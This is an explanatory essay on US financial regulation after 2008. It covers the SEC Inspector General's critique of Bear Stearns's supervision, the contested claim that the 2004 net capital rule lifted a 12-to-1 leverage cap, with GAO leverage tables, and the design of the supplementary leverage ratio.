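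In the spring of 2006, problems at one of Bear's subsidiaries alerted the staff to risks that Kyle believed were precisely the kinds that grew into the subprime crisis within a year. The staff did not get Bear to add a collapse of the subprime market to its stress scenarios or to cut its subprime holdings. By July 2007 Bear was reporting $570 million of losses in a single month. The auditors did not claim that Bear's scenarios were worse than other firms'.

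A loan to one of Bear's own hedge funds shows how a model-based capital charge can be too low. Two of the funds collapsed in June 2007, and Bear had lent to the larger one, High Grade, through repos backed by the fund's securities. Suppose Bear has lent 100 against collateral worth 100, and the fund has nothing else. Bear loses 10 if the collateral falls to 90, but the fund keeps the gain if it rises to 110. Bear therefore carries all the risk of owning the securities with none of the profit, and Kyle argued that Bear should hold at least as much capital against the loan as against the securities themselves. He suspected that Bear had held less, and he found no evidence that the SEC had pushed it to hold significantly more. Bear eventually took over much of the fund's remaining portfolio and wrote down its value.

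The auditors criticized the program only briefly on leverage. It set no leverage limit, and although the staff knew that Bear's leverage was high, they did not ask the firm to lower it. In early 2006 the staff believed that Bear was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which suggested that the firm thought its published leverage affected how the market saw it. The auditors contrasted the program with the earlier 15-to-1 limit on debt to net capital, but this comparison is weak because the large firms had long since chosen the 1975 alternative method instead. Banking regulators already had a leverage limit, and the auditors sensibly recommended that the SEC reconsider whether, and when, to set one for these groups.

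The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' annual reports, received Bear Stearns's 2006 report in February 2007 but did not ask about its subprime exposure until September 27. Bear's reply was due on October 12 and arrived on January 31, 2008. The division finished reviewing it on April 2, after Bear had collapsed. Its reviewers also did not know what information the SEC staff who monitored Bear were getting from the firm. The division responded that it had met its own deadline, and that Bear had added subprime figures to its public filings from October 2007, soon after receiving the questions.

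### The division's reply

The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed in its process, premises, analysis, and key findings". It criticized the process, saying that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or Bear's managers on critical points, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before drafting his part, and that much of the evidence came from informal notes that did not record all the work done. The Inspector General's office said that it had been in contact with the division's management weekly, and sometimes daily, for months. It also said that it had removed one finding and rewritten another after the division's comments, and that the division had never answered two sets of written questions.

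On substance, the division gave three examples of error:

- The auditors had written that parent companies had to maintain a 10 percent capital ratio. The division replied that they only had to report one.
- The auditors had cited a passage of the Basel standards on concentrated credit risk, while Bear's mortgage holdings were a market risk.
- The auditors had criticized Bear for pricing mortgage securities from recent trades more than from models. Accounting standards prefer recent trades.

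The Inspector General called these points relatively minor even if true. The first one matters, but it does little to defend the division. The auditors had taken the 10 percent requirement from the SEC's own published description of the program. If the division was right, the SEC had given large firms a lower capital charge at the broker-dealer in return for a group ratio it did not claim the power to enforce. On pricing, the division was right about accounting, but Kyle was worried about what would happen once trading stopped and only the models were left for pricing.

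The division's best argument was that the crisis was larger than its standards were designed to withstand. IndyMac, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG had all failed or needed rescue by the time it wrote, and none of them was in the program. It compared its standards to a ten-foot levee, built where international rules required eight, that met a fifteen-foot storm surge. This is a good reason not to blame Bear's collapse on the SEC alone, but it does not explain why the staff asked for so little after seeing risks grow in 2006 and 2007. The division also accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, including the one on leverage limits.

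### Too little power, or power left unused

Cox announced the end of the program on September 26, 2008. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he wrote that the previous six months had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". Investment banks could leave at any time, which weakened the program's authority, and Congress had given no agency the legal power to supervise them. In July he had asked Congress for a mandatory system in which the SEC could set capital and liquidity standards and, if a firm weakened, restrict its operations or make it sell businesses. Hamilton (2008), in *SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities Program Ended*, wrote that the program had lost its purpose because the investment banks were gone or had become bank holding companies.

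The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, took a harsher view in January 2011, concluding that the crisis was avoidable and that those in charge had ignored or discounted the warnings. According to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, the commission found that the SEC could have required more capital and halted risky practices at the big investment banks, but did neither. The commission split along party lines, and two dissents accompanied the majority's report, according to InvestmentNews' *Government panel report is more sizzle than steak*.

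The audit gives more support to the commission than to Cox. It contains no case of Bear Stearns refusing an SEC request, and most of the failures it describes are cases where the staff never asked. The division did tell the auditors that the firms' freedom to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted stricter requirements, which could have discouraged staff from asking. But a firm that left would have lost its smaller deductions and faced restrictions in Europe unless it found another group supervisor. After Bear collapsed, the SEC got the remaining firms to hold more liquidity and borrow for longer terms under the same voluntary program. This is some evidence that it could have done so earlier, although by then the firms had urgent reasons of their own to agree.

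Regulators with full legal powers did not do much better. *Financial Regulation*, Orice Williams's (2009) Senate testimony for GAO, reports on a review of examination records from 2006 to 2008 at a small number of large institutions. Bank and securities regulators had found many weaknesses in risk management before the crisis. They told GAO that they had not acted forcefully because the institutions looked financially strong and their managers had presented plans to improve. Examiners let at least one institution keep using models it had not tested. GAO did not name the firms, and the sample was too small to generalize from. Still, the findings closely resemble what the auditors found at Bear Stearns, and they suggest that a statute alone would not have changed the outcome.

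John Coffee (2009), a law professor at Columbia, thought the SEC was the wrong agency to supervise investment banks. He told the Senate that on these matters it might be more prone than other agencies to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. He wanted a single regulator to oversee the capital of every institution that was too big to fail.

### What survived

Cox's announcement ended the SEC's supervision of parent companies, but the option for broker-dealers to calculate capital with their own models stayed. Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division that ran the program, had helped design the older net capital rule. He criticized the models option in American Banker's *SEC Exemption That Fanned Crisis Remains on the Books*, an opinion piece written after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform law that followed the crisis. Six of the largest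 broker-dealers still used their own models, while about 5,000 others used standard haircuts. Pickard objected most to the use of models for securities with no ready market. He wanted the SEC to bring back fixed charges for everything a broker-dealer held on its own account.

Pickard overstated how little had changed. Group supervision continued under the Federal Reserve, which imposed a leverage ratio that the SEC never had. The SEC had also partly reversed the change that troubled him by having the firms return, in January 2010, to standard deductions for illiquid mortgage securities, where the models had failed most badly. Pickard mentioned "informal adjustments" by the SEC's staff but doubted that they were enough.

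The SEC raised the formal minimums in 2019, as part of rules that mostly concerned dealers in security-based swaps, which are derivatives tied to particular stocks, bonds or loans. A broker-dealer that uses its own models now needs at least $5 billion of tentative net capital, up from $1 billion, and at least $1 billion of net capital, up from $500 million. The SEC also raised the early warning level, below which a firm must notify it, from $5 billion to $6 billion. For firms already subject to the $5 billion warning level, the main effect was that this level became a legal minimum.

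## The dispute over whether the 2004 rule let leverage rise

Lee Pickard, who wanted the SEC to bring back fixed charges, also appears to have been the first to argue in print that the 2004 change had caused the investment banks' heavy borrowing. In American Banker on August 8, 2008, five months after Bear Stearns collapsed, he wrote that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its net capital, and that firms had stayed well below that. He argued that if Bear and the other large firms had still faced this limit and standard haircuts, they could not have taken on so much debt without raising a lot more capital.

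Over the next few months this became a simpler story, in which the SEC had capped the leverage of investment banks at 12 to 1, then lifted the cap in April 2004 and left the banks free to go past 30 to 1. Several eminent economists repeated it. That account of the rule is wrong, because the large firms had no such cap. It is harder to say whether the change raised their leverage indirectly.

### How the claim spread

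The New York Sun published *Ex-SEC Official Blames Agency for Blow-Up* on September 18, 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy. In it, Pickard now blamed the rule change for the failures of Lehman, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, calling it "the primary reason for all of the losses". The newspaper added that the SEC's program had let firms raise their ratio of debt to net capital, in Merrill's case to as much as 40 to 1.

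The story reached a national audience on October 3, when the New York Times put Stephen Labaton's *Agency's '04 Rule Let Banks Pile Up New Debt* (2008) on its front page. Labaton explained that the rule applied to the banks' "brokerage units" and that the SEC's exemption released billions of dollars these units had held against losses. He wrote that each firm took advantage of the looser rules and that leverage at Bear Stearns rose sharply to 33 to 1, but that figure was for the whole Bear Stearns group, which the net capital rule had never covered. The article also defined leverage inconsistently, first as borrowing compared with total assets, a ratio that can't exceed 1 at a solvent firm, and in the next sentence as dollars of debt per dollar of equity. Labaton was more accurate in writing that the 2004 decision gave the SEC its first view of the banks' mortgage investments and that the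 agency never made real use of it, which is close to what the SEC's own auditors had found.

Retellings did not distinguish the brokerage unit from the group. Mother Jones' *Sparsely Attended* (2008), a blog post from the same day, said the SEC had voted to raise allowable leverage instead of keeping it at "statutory levels", although no statute set a level. ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles*, a summary of Labaton's article, referred to the deals the banks were making with "the new leverage".

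Well-known academics then made similar claims. Niall Ferguson, a historian, wrote in *Wall Street Lays Another Egg* (2008) that the SEC had exempted the five largest firms from a regulation capping their debt at 12 times their capital. John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, wrote in *Analyzing the Credit Crisis* (2008) that the limit in effect was 15 to 1, and thought it predictable that leverage rose after the firms joined the SEC's program. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in *Capitalist Fools* (2009) that the SEC had raised the permitted ratio, previously 12 to 1, to 30 to 1 or higher. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, was more careful in *Six Errors on the Path to the Financial Crisis* (2009), calling 12 to 1 "typical" before the change and saying that leverage then shot up to about 33 to 1.

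*This Time Is Different* (2009), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's history of financial crises, omitted the original number and referred to the SEC's decision "to allow investment banks to triple their leverage ratios". Jane D'Arista, an economist, told a House committee in October 2009 that the SEC had relaxed the limit from $12 to $30 per dollar of capital. Gautam Mukunda and Major General William Troy raised the upper figure to 40 in the US Army War College's quarterly.

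These writers had good reasons to find the story convincing. The firms had asked for the change, and the SEC had predicted that it would cut their haircuts by about 40 percent. The investment banks were far more leveraged at the end of 2007 than at the end of 2003. Over the same period, according to GAO, combined leverage fell slightly, from 13.7-to-1 to 13.4-to-1, at five large bank groups that had to meet a separate leverage ratio. The size of the supposed jump mattered too, because a 3 percent loss is enough to wipe out a firm leveraged 33 to 1, as Blinder pointed out. Within four years of joining the SEC's program, all five investment banks had failed, sold themselves or become bank holding companies. This evidence would make the case against the SEC nearly complete if it had really removed a 12-to-1 cap on these firms.

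### Sirri's rebuttal

Erik Sirri ran the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which had supervised the five firms. In March 2009 he told senators that the use of Basel standards had not reduced capital at the broker-dealers (Sirri, 2009, *Testimony Concerning Lessons Learned in Risk Management Oversight at Federal Financial Regulators*). He replied to the critics more fully on April 9 in a speech to the National Economists Club, *Securities Markets and Regulatory Reform* (SEC, 2009). Sirri was defending his own division, but most of what he said was about the text of the rule, which anyone can check.

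He argued that 12 was only the warning level in the basic test, which leaves out repos and other well-secured borrowing. The hypothetical broker-dealer described earlier passed that test at 7.7 to 1, though its balance-sheet leverage was 32 to 1. Anyone who says that leverage went from 12 to 33 is therefore comparing one subsidiary's mostly unsecured debts, divided by its net capital, with a whole group's assets, divided by its equity. The figure could rise that much without the firm borrowing any more.

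The large firms had chosen the 1975 alternative method over the basic test, and Sirri dated their use of it to the late 1970s. So the aggregate-debt limit in Pickard's first article would not have stopped Bear Stearns from borrowing even in 2003. The 2004 amendment left both tests in place.

Before 2004 the SEC set no capital standard for the parent companies, so no SEC rule capped their leverage either. The net capital rule covers the broker-dealer, and Sirri noted that the riskiest business often took place in other subsidiaries, which dealt in privately negotiated derivatives or made and held real estate and corporate loans. GAO also found that neither the parents nor their broker-dealers had faced an explicit leverage limit without risk weights, before or after the SEC created its program. The amendment thus added an expectation, a 10 percent risk-based capital ratio, for the same parent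 companies whose leverage the critics put at 33 to 1.

Sirri also said that the change "did not undo any leverage restriction", which was slightly overstated, because haircuts restrict leverage indirectly. A broker-dealer with $6 billion of tentative net capital that wants to show its trading partners $3 billion of net capital can have up to $3 billion of haircuts. If the average haircut on its own positions is 3 percent, it can hold $100 billion of them. If models lower the average by 40 percent, to 1.8 percent, it can hold $167 billion with the same capital.

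SEC staff acknowledged to GAO that smaller haircuts allowed firms to take larger positions and increase their leverage, but said that the firms generally had not done so after joining the program. According to the staff, most of the leverage at the broker-dealers came from loans to customers, repos and stock lending, which customers and trading partners asked for and which the firms secured with collateral that they revalued every day. This lending exposes the firm to little market risk, so smaller haircuts would do little to expand it. Officials at one of the five firms told GAO that the firm had joined to get another measure of its capital adequacy, and that market factors and business opportunities had probably driven the later rise in its leverage. These explanations are plausible, but they come from the regulator that wrote the rule and a firm that benefited from it.

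Sirri's last argument, on policy, was that leverage limits can give false comfort because the danger depends on what a firm owns and how it borrows. The SEC gave GAO a similar reason for never setting a plain leverage limit for the parents, adding that such a limit tempts firms to move exposures off the balance sheet. This is a fair objection to relying on a leverage limit alone, but a plain limit would have helped where the firms' own estimates of risk were wrong, as they were with mortgages.

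### Leverage before and after the change

GAO took the ratio of total assets to equity from the firms' annual reports. The combined column covers all five firms, including Bear Stearns, for which GAO published no separate series.

| Year-end | Goldman Sachs | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch | Morgan Stanley | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
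| 2003 | 18.7 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| 2004 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| 2005 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 30.8 | 24.8 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 30.5 |

People who reject the 12-to-1 story often cite GAO's remark that three of the four firms were more leveraged at the end of 1998 than at the end of 2006. This is true of Goldman, Lehman and Merrill, but by the end of 2007 only Goldman was still below its 1998 ratio. Lehman and Merrill had passed theirs, and Morgan Stanley was more than ten points above its own. The combined ratio had also passed its 1998 level.

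The firms' older annual reports support the rebuttal better. They show that the old rule had not kept investment banks anywhere near 12 to 1. Debt to equity was 38.2 to 1 at Lehman in 1993, 34.2 to 1 at Merrill in 1997, and 35 to 1 at Bear Stearns and 31.6 to 1 at Goldman in 1998. (Debt to equity is one less than assets to equity, so Merrill's 31.9 in the table is 30.9 on this measure.) Each of these 1990s ratios is higher than any the same firm reported at a year-end from 2004 to 2007. Morgan Stanley is the exception, since its 2007 ratio was its highest since at least 1993.

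The large investment banks' high leverage was public knowledge well before 2004. In April 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior regulators, reported on the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund known for its heavy borrowing. The group noted that the five largest investment banks had average leverage of 27 to 1 at the end of 1998. The hedge fund's ratio was 28 to 1.

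The size of the rise in leverage depends on the starting year, so either side can choose one that supports its case. The five firms' leverage was at its lowest in GAO's ten-year series at the end of 2003, so measuring from then gives the largest rise, while measuring from 1998 makes the rise look small. The increase after 2003 still needs an explanation. The firms' assets grew from $2.03 trillion to $4.27 trillion in four years, while their equity grew from $96 billion to $140 billion. At 2003 leverage, $140 billion of equity would have supported about $2.95 trillion of assets, $1.3 trillion less than the firms held.

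### The timing

If smaller haircuts caused the rise, leverage should have climbed after each firm began to use them. Merrill switched to its own models on January 1, 2005, and Goldman followed that spring. Bear Stearns, Lehman and Morgan Stanley switched on December 1, 2005, the first day of their 2006 fiscal year. These three firms' year-end figures for 2005 are therefore from the day before they adopted the new method.

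| Firm | Began using its own models | Leverage, end of 2003 | Last year-end before the switch | End of 2006 | End of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | January 2005 | 17.2 | 21.8 (2004) | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Goldman Sachs | Spring 2005 | 18.7 | 21.2 (2004) | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | December 2005 | 23.7 | 24.4 (2005) | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Morgan Stanley | December 2005 | 24.2 | 30.8 (2005) | 31.7 | 33.4 |

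Morgan Stanley is the strongest counterexample to the critics' claim. Its leverage ratio rose by 6.6 points in the two years before it switched to the new method and by 2.6 in the two years after. Merrill's fell from 21.8 to 19.1 in 2005, its first year under the method. Goldman's rose by four points in the year it switched, which fits the critics' claim, but fell in 2006.

The four firms' combined figures give a rough idea of how much of the rise in leverage the rule could explain. Their ratios rose by a total of 38.4 points between the end of 2003 and the end of 2007. Of these, 14.4 points came before the firms switched, so the rule change cannot easily account for them. Only 4.7 points came between the switch and the end of 2006, and the other 19.3 came in 2007.

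The jump in 2007 is more ambiguous. Losses alone raise leverage, and the firms had heavy mortgage losses that year, especially at Merrill. But the five firms' combined assets also rose by $620 billion while their equity fell from $142 billion to $140 billion, so most of the increase in the combined ratio came from the new assets. A plain leverage limit on the parent companies would have forced them to raise equity or stop growing. Smaller haircuts at the broker-dealers may have made the growth a little easier, though the timing is no evidence of a link.

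Critics could answer the objection about timing by arguing that the firms borrowed in anticipation of the rule. The SEC published its proposal in October 2003, so the firms knew that relief was likely, and a parent that expected to draw capital out of its broker-dealer the next year might have expanded early. But the parents had no leverage cap, so they did not need to wait for the rule, and no direct evidence has turned up that any of them planned this way. Rising asset prices are a simpler explanation for the gradual increase in leverage from 2003 to 2006. GAO found that securities firms have historically added leverage when asset prices rise, whatever rule was in force.

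The comparison with the bank groups is also less clear-cut than it first seems, because GAO's five bank groups include Citigroup and JP Morgan, whose broker-dealers also had permission to use their own models. The five groups' combined leverage still stayed flat, which suggests that smaller haircuts do not by themselves raise a group's leverage, at least where the group has to meet its own leverage ratio. However, GAO published only their combined figure, and some banks had set up separate entities to hold mortgage assets that they did not want on their balance sheets.

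### What year-end figures hide

A firm can borrow heavily for most of a quarter and reduce its debt just before the reporting date, as SEC staff suspected Bear Stearns of doing. Year-end figures may therefore understate leverage both before and after 2004, and a change in this practice could create a false trend or hide a real one.

Quarterly reports have the same weakness, but they give figures for four dates a year, and they make leverage in the 1990s look even higher. Bear Stearns's highest debt-to-equity ratio in any quarterly report after 2004 was 32.5 to 1, and every quarterly report it filed from early 1997 to mid-1999 showed a higher ratio. Merrill's highest after 2004 was 27.5 to 1, and all seven of its quarterly reports from early 1997 to early 1999 were above that. Lehman reported 54.2 to 1 in the first quarter of its 1994 fiscal year.

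The ratio also ignores differences in risk. The investment banks preferred a "net leverage" figure, which excluded low-risk assets such as collateralized loans to customers and was much lower than the ordinary ratio. At least one credit rating agency used net leverage to judge the banks, which needed a rating of about A to trade derivatives and do other business that depended on their credit. Before 2004, rating agencies were the main outside check on how much the banks' parent companies borrowed.

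Even if the investment banks were as leveraged in 1998 as in 2007, the 2004 change may still have made their balance sheets riskier. Its smaller deductions for securities with no ready market reduced the capital a broker-dealer needed to hold them, relative to other assets. Similarly, regulators adopted a rule in late 2001 that sharply reduced the capital commercial banks needed for highly rated mortgage securities, and the banks' holdings of mortgage-related securities rose steadily once it took effect. That is consistent with capital charges influencing what firms buy, though demand for mortgage securities was also growing for other reasons. The leverage series doesn't show whether the new deductions changed what the investment banks owned.

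### Capital that the parent could take out

One version of the critics' claim still holds. The parent company could withdraw the capital freed by smaller haircuts, as the SEC had expected, and use it in businesses that the net capital rule does not cover.

Moving money between subsidiaries doesn't change a group's total equity, so the group's leverage rises only if the parent uses the moved money to support new assets. Suppose a group has 10 of equity, with 6 in a broker-dealer that has 120 of assets and 4 in other businesses that have 60. Its leverage is 18 to 1. The parent moves 1 from the broker-dealer to the other businesses, which keep their leverage at 15 to 1 and so grow to 75 of assets. The group's leverage is now 19.5 to 1. The broker-dealer still has 120 of assets, but its leverage has risen from 20 to 1 to 24 to 1.

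The clearest evidence that a firm moved capital comes from Merrill Lynch, which disclosed in its annual report for 2005 that it had taken $2.5 billion out of its broker-dealer in two withdrawals. The report said the 2004 change was intended to "reduce regulatory capital costs" and that the broker-dealer expected to reduce its excess capital further. At Merrill's group leverage that year, $2.5 billion could support roughly $48 billion of assets, or about 7 percent of its balance sheet. The withdrawals worked as the SEC had predicted, but the group's leverage fell in 2005 because its equity grew from $31.4 billion to $35.6 billion.

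The evidence for the other firms is less complete. Bear Stearns, Lehman and Morgan Stanley each reported a large increase in net capital for the first quarter in which they used their own models, as one would expect when deductions shrink. Bear and Lehman later reported decreases. Withdrawals could explain the decreases, but net capital at these firms had also fluctuated before the change, and none of the three disclosed a withdrawal. Lehman and Goldman did not deplete the capital of their broker-dealers. Equity in Lehman's rose after the switch, and partners' capital in Goldman's grew from $4.2 billion at the end of the 2004 fiscal year to $6.2 billion at the end of 2007.

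In a letter that GAO printed with its 2009 report, the SEC wrote that the broker-dealers' tentative net capital had stayed "relatively stable" after the firms switched, and in some cases had increased significantly. It also complained that commentators had mischaracterized the 2004 change. But the 2004 rule also let firms count securities with no ready market toward tentative net capital. A firm could start counting $1 billion of these, pay $1 billion in cash to its parent, and report the same total as before with $1 billion less in liquid assets. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the broker-dealers' capital before and after the switch, with or without a correction for this.

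A rough upper estimate of the rule change's effect is about $380 billion in added assets. This assumes that all five firms withdrew as much capital as Merrill did and built assets on it at the 30.5 to 1 leverage of late 2007. The total is a little under a third of the $1.3 trillion in assets they held beyond what their 2003 leverage would have allowed. The SEC estimated in 2004 that models would free about $1.2 billion of capital at each firm, which gives a figure half as large. Both calculations assume that the firms used every dollar and would not have found the capital elsewhere, so the true number is probably lower. It could be higher if the savings grew along with the balance sheets and the firms withdrew more than they disclosed. These estimates suggest that the rule change might have been a secondary cause of the rise in leverage but was unlikely to be the main one.

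The events of 2008 are consistent with the narrower claim but don't prove it. Bear Stearns's broker-dealer still reported adequate net capital when the group collapsed, and apparently would have had enough under the old haircuts too. Lehman's broker-dealer stayed out of the parent's bankruptcy filing and kept operating until Barclays bought its customer accounts and other assets a few days later. The SEC's defenders conclude that the net capital rule worked as intended, by protecting the customers of broker-dealers. A critic can reply that the broker-dealers came through because the dangerous assets were elsewhere in the group, where capital released by the new method could have helped fund them.

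### The Commission's finding and why the error lasted

In its January 2011 report, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that leverage at the five investment banks had been higher in the late 1990s, then fell, and rose again over the life of the SEC's program. It concluded that this history suggests the program was "not solely responsible" for the changes. The program could still have been partly responsible, but the Commission did not try to estimate how much. In summarizing Sirri's speech, the Commission wrote that net capital at the "investment bank" had been stable. Sirri had been talking about the broker-dealers, so the Commission repeated a confusion it had explained in the same report.

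Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and Mark Mueller used the episode as a case study in *Warning: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous to Your Wealth!* (2010). They quoted Blinder, Coffee, Stiglitz and Susan Woodward, a former chief economist of the SEC, and pointed out that annual reports and two GAO reports contradicted all four. Lo and Mueller were struck that informed people could "be so easily misled on a relatively simple and empirically verifiable issue". In their view, people accept without checking whatever fits their existing view of the world, especially in a crisis, when the pressure to find an explanation is high.

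People who already believed that deregulation had caused the crisis probably accepted the story of a lifted cap partly for that reason. They also had reason to trust its source, Pickard, who had run the SEC division in charge of the net capital rule when the agency adopted it in 1975 and seemed well placed to know what it did. But his recollections don't match the record. In the fall of 2008 he estimated that most firms had never gone above 8 to 1 before the 2004 program, whereas an SEC release from 1980 had put the industry's debt at nearly 18 times its equity. Part of the mismatch may come from the measures, since his figure was for debt to net capital and the SEC's was for debt to equity, a difference that readers would have missed if they took both as "leverage".

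Lo and Mueller wrote that GAO had documented higher leverage before 2000 than after the rule change, but in GAO's series three of the four firms were more leveraged at the end of 2007 than at the end of 1998. Their statement holds for most of the firms only if the older annual reports and the quarterly filings are added to GAO's series.

Two of the prominent writers later changed their accounts. Ferguson noted in the *Harvard Business Review* in summer 2009 that Bear Stearns, Goldman, Merrill and Morgan Stanley averaged leverage of 26 to 1 from 1993 to 2002. Stiglitz acknowledged in his book *Freefall* (2010) that leverage at the large investment banks had been as high as 29 to 1 in 2002, and referred readers to Sirri's speech and the New York Sun article. The New York Times had not corrected Labaton's article when Lo and Mueller wrote. On January 27, 2011, the day the Commission published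 its report, the economist Robert Hall told a symposium at MIT that the SEC had "removed its capital requirements on investment banks" in 2004, and that Lehman had therefore faced no limit on its leverage.

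## The supplementary leverage ratio, from adoption to the end of pandemic relief

When Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies in 2008, they came under the Federal Reserve's existing leverage limit. That limit now requires Tier 1 capital of at least 4 percent of the assets on a group's balance sheet, and it excludes many off-balance-sheet commitments. In 2008, most foreign banks faced no leverage limit.

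After the crisis, international regulators wanted a broader measure. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014), many banks had built up heavy leverage while reporting strong risk-based ratios, and the forced sales that followed made the crisis worse. In 2010 the Committee introduced a leverage ratio without risk weights as a backstop and planned to test a 3 percent minimum until 2017. US regulators adopted the supplementary leverage ratio (SLR), with the same 3 percent minimum, in July 2013.

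### What counts as exposure

The SLR is Tier 1 capital divided by "total leverage exposure". Every asset on the balance sheet counts at roughly its accounting value, and a bank generally may not subtract collateral or set deposits against loans. A derivative counts at what it would cost to replace today, plus an allowance for how far that cost might rise.

Credit derivatives get stricter treatment. Suppose a bank sells protection against default on $100 million of a company's bonds. The contract may be worth nothing on the day of the sale, but if the company defaults, the bank loses about as much as if it had owned the bonds. The bank therefore counts the full $100 million, minus any matching protection it has bought on the same company. Unused credit lines count in part, for example at half their size if they run for more than a year.

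These additions are large. Using 2012 data, US regulators estimated that a 5 percent SLR was about as demanding as a 7.2 percent requirement under the older ratio, which implies that exposure averaged about 1.4 times balance-sheet assets.

The US agencies revised the measure in September 2014, in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2014). Under the revision, a bank averages its balance-sheet assets over every day of the quarter instead of over three month-ends, so it gains very little from the quarter-end trimming that SEC staff had suspected at Bear Stearns. For example, a bank with assets of 1,000 for 85 days and 900 for the last five would have averaged about 967 under the earlier version, based on month-ends of 1,000, 1,000 and 900. Its daily average is 994.

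Banks may also have reacted to the new definition before it took effect. Supervisors first expected it to raise exposure at the eight largest groups by 8.5 percent, but a few months later they expected only 2.6 percent. They attributed the difference to banks canceling offsetting credit derivatives, possibly in response to the proposal.

### Five percent for the group, six for the bank

The agencies had already gone well beyond Basel for those eight groups. Their enhanced supplementary leverage ratio (eSLR) applied to Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. The agencies published it in May 2014 in another of the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2014) notices, and it took full effect in January 2018.

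| Requirement | Tier 1 capital, percent of exposure | Most exposure per 1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basel minimum and basic SLR | 3 | 33 |
| eSLR, holding company | More than 5 | 20 |
| eSLR, insured bank subsidiary | 6 | 17 |

When a holding company's ratio falls to 5 percent or below, the Federal Reserve limits its dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, even if it still meets the minimum. The limits tighten as the ratio falls further. A bank below 6 percent loses its "well capitalized" status in the system regulators use to deal with weak banks early.

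The agencies went above Basel's 3 percent minimum mainly because it would not have done much before the crisis. About half of the covered groups that were bank holding companies in 2006 would have met it. The agencies also pointed out that the 2013 reforms had raised risk-based requirements by more than leverage requirements. Without a higher leverage limit, a bank would have had more room to reduce its risk-weighted assets, by changing its holdings or its models, before reaching the leverage limit. Higher capital might also offset the cheap funding that the largest banks got because lenders expected the government to rescue them.

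The 2006 figures are good evidence that 3 percent was too low, but they don't show that 5 and 6 percent were right. The agencies chose those two numbers to keep roughly the old relationship between the leverage and risk-based requirements, and the old one-point gap between a holding company and a well-capitalized bank. This was reasonable, though it assumed that the old relationship had been a good one.

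### What the banks said in 2013

The proposal drew about 30 comments. Small banks, public interest groups and most members of the public supported it, and some wanted 8 percent for the bank subsidiaries. The large banks and their trade associations opposed it. Three of these associations, representing the securities industry, bankers generally and large financial companies, commented jointly, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *SIFMA, ABA and FSR Submit Comments to U.S. Federal Regulators* (2013).

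The industry repeated the complaint that foreign rivals would face lower requirements. The agencies replied that US banks had been subject to a leverage ratio for decades without visible harm, while most foreign banks had no such requirement, and that strong capital attracts customers and lenders.

The more serious objection was that the eSLR would become the binding constraint and drive banks out of safe, low-margin business. Suppose a dealer lends 100 overnight against Treasury bonds, funds the loan with a repo of its own, and earns an annual margin of 0.1 percentage points. The risk-based requirement is close to zero, but if the leverage ratio binds at 5 percent, the dealer needs 5 of capital to earn 0.10 a year, a return of 2 percent. If its shareholders want 10 percent, it must charge a much wider margin or stop lending. One commenter listed cash, Treasuries, repo lending and ordinary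 interest-rate swaps among the business that large banks might find uneconomical.

A study submitted with one comment letter estimated a capital shortfall of $69 billion. Under a tougher definition of exposure that Basel was then considering, the estimated shortfall rose to $202 billion, and the leverage ratio became the binding constraint for banks holding 67 percent of the largest groups' assets. Basel later softened that definition, so the $202 billion and 67 percent estimates assume a rule that was never adopted.

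The agencies replied that a bank with more equity is safer, so its lenders should charge it less, which recovers part of the cost. They added that a bank that swaps Treasuries for risky loans raises its risk-weighted assets until the risk-based requirement becomes the binding one. This limits the shift toward risk, but by relying on it the agencies conceded that the incentive exists.

In *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2020), Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan compared securities held by banks under the new rule with those held by other large banks. The covered banks moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities, starting almost exactly when the agencies finished the rule in 2014, more than three years before the banks had to comply. Overall risk at these banks did not rise, apparently because their capital had also risen.

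Many commenters also asked the agencies to leave cash, Treasuries and deposits at the Federal Reserve out of the calculation. This mattered especially to custody banks, which hold securities for investors. In a panic, their clients sell securities and leave the cash on deposit, so the bank's balance sheet grows whether or not it wants the money. The agencies refused, writing that leaving out a category of assets would let banks finance it "exclusively with debt" and that a leverage limit was not supposed to distinguish between assets. Within six years, Congress and then the agencies had made these exceptions.

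Meanwhile, the large banks raised the capital they needed. On 2012 data, the holding companies would have needed another $63 billion to clear 5 percent, and their main banks another $89 billion to reach 6 percent. On data from the end of 2013, those shortfalls had fallen to $22 billion and $38 billion. In the first half of 2014, the eight groups increased their Tier 1 capital by 9.3 percent and their exposure by 2.9 percent.

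### The custody banks' exception

In section 402 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018, Congress directed the agencies to exclude certain central-bank deposits from the SLR for any group "predominantly engaged" in custody and related services. A group can exclude only as much as its custody and similar clients have on deposit with it. For example, a group with $60 billion at the Federal Reserve and $50 billion of such client deposits excludes $50 billion.

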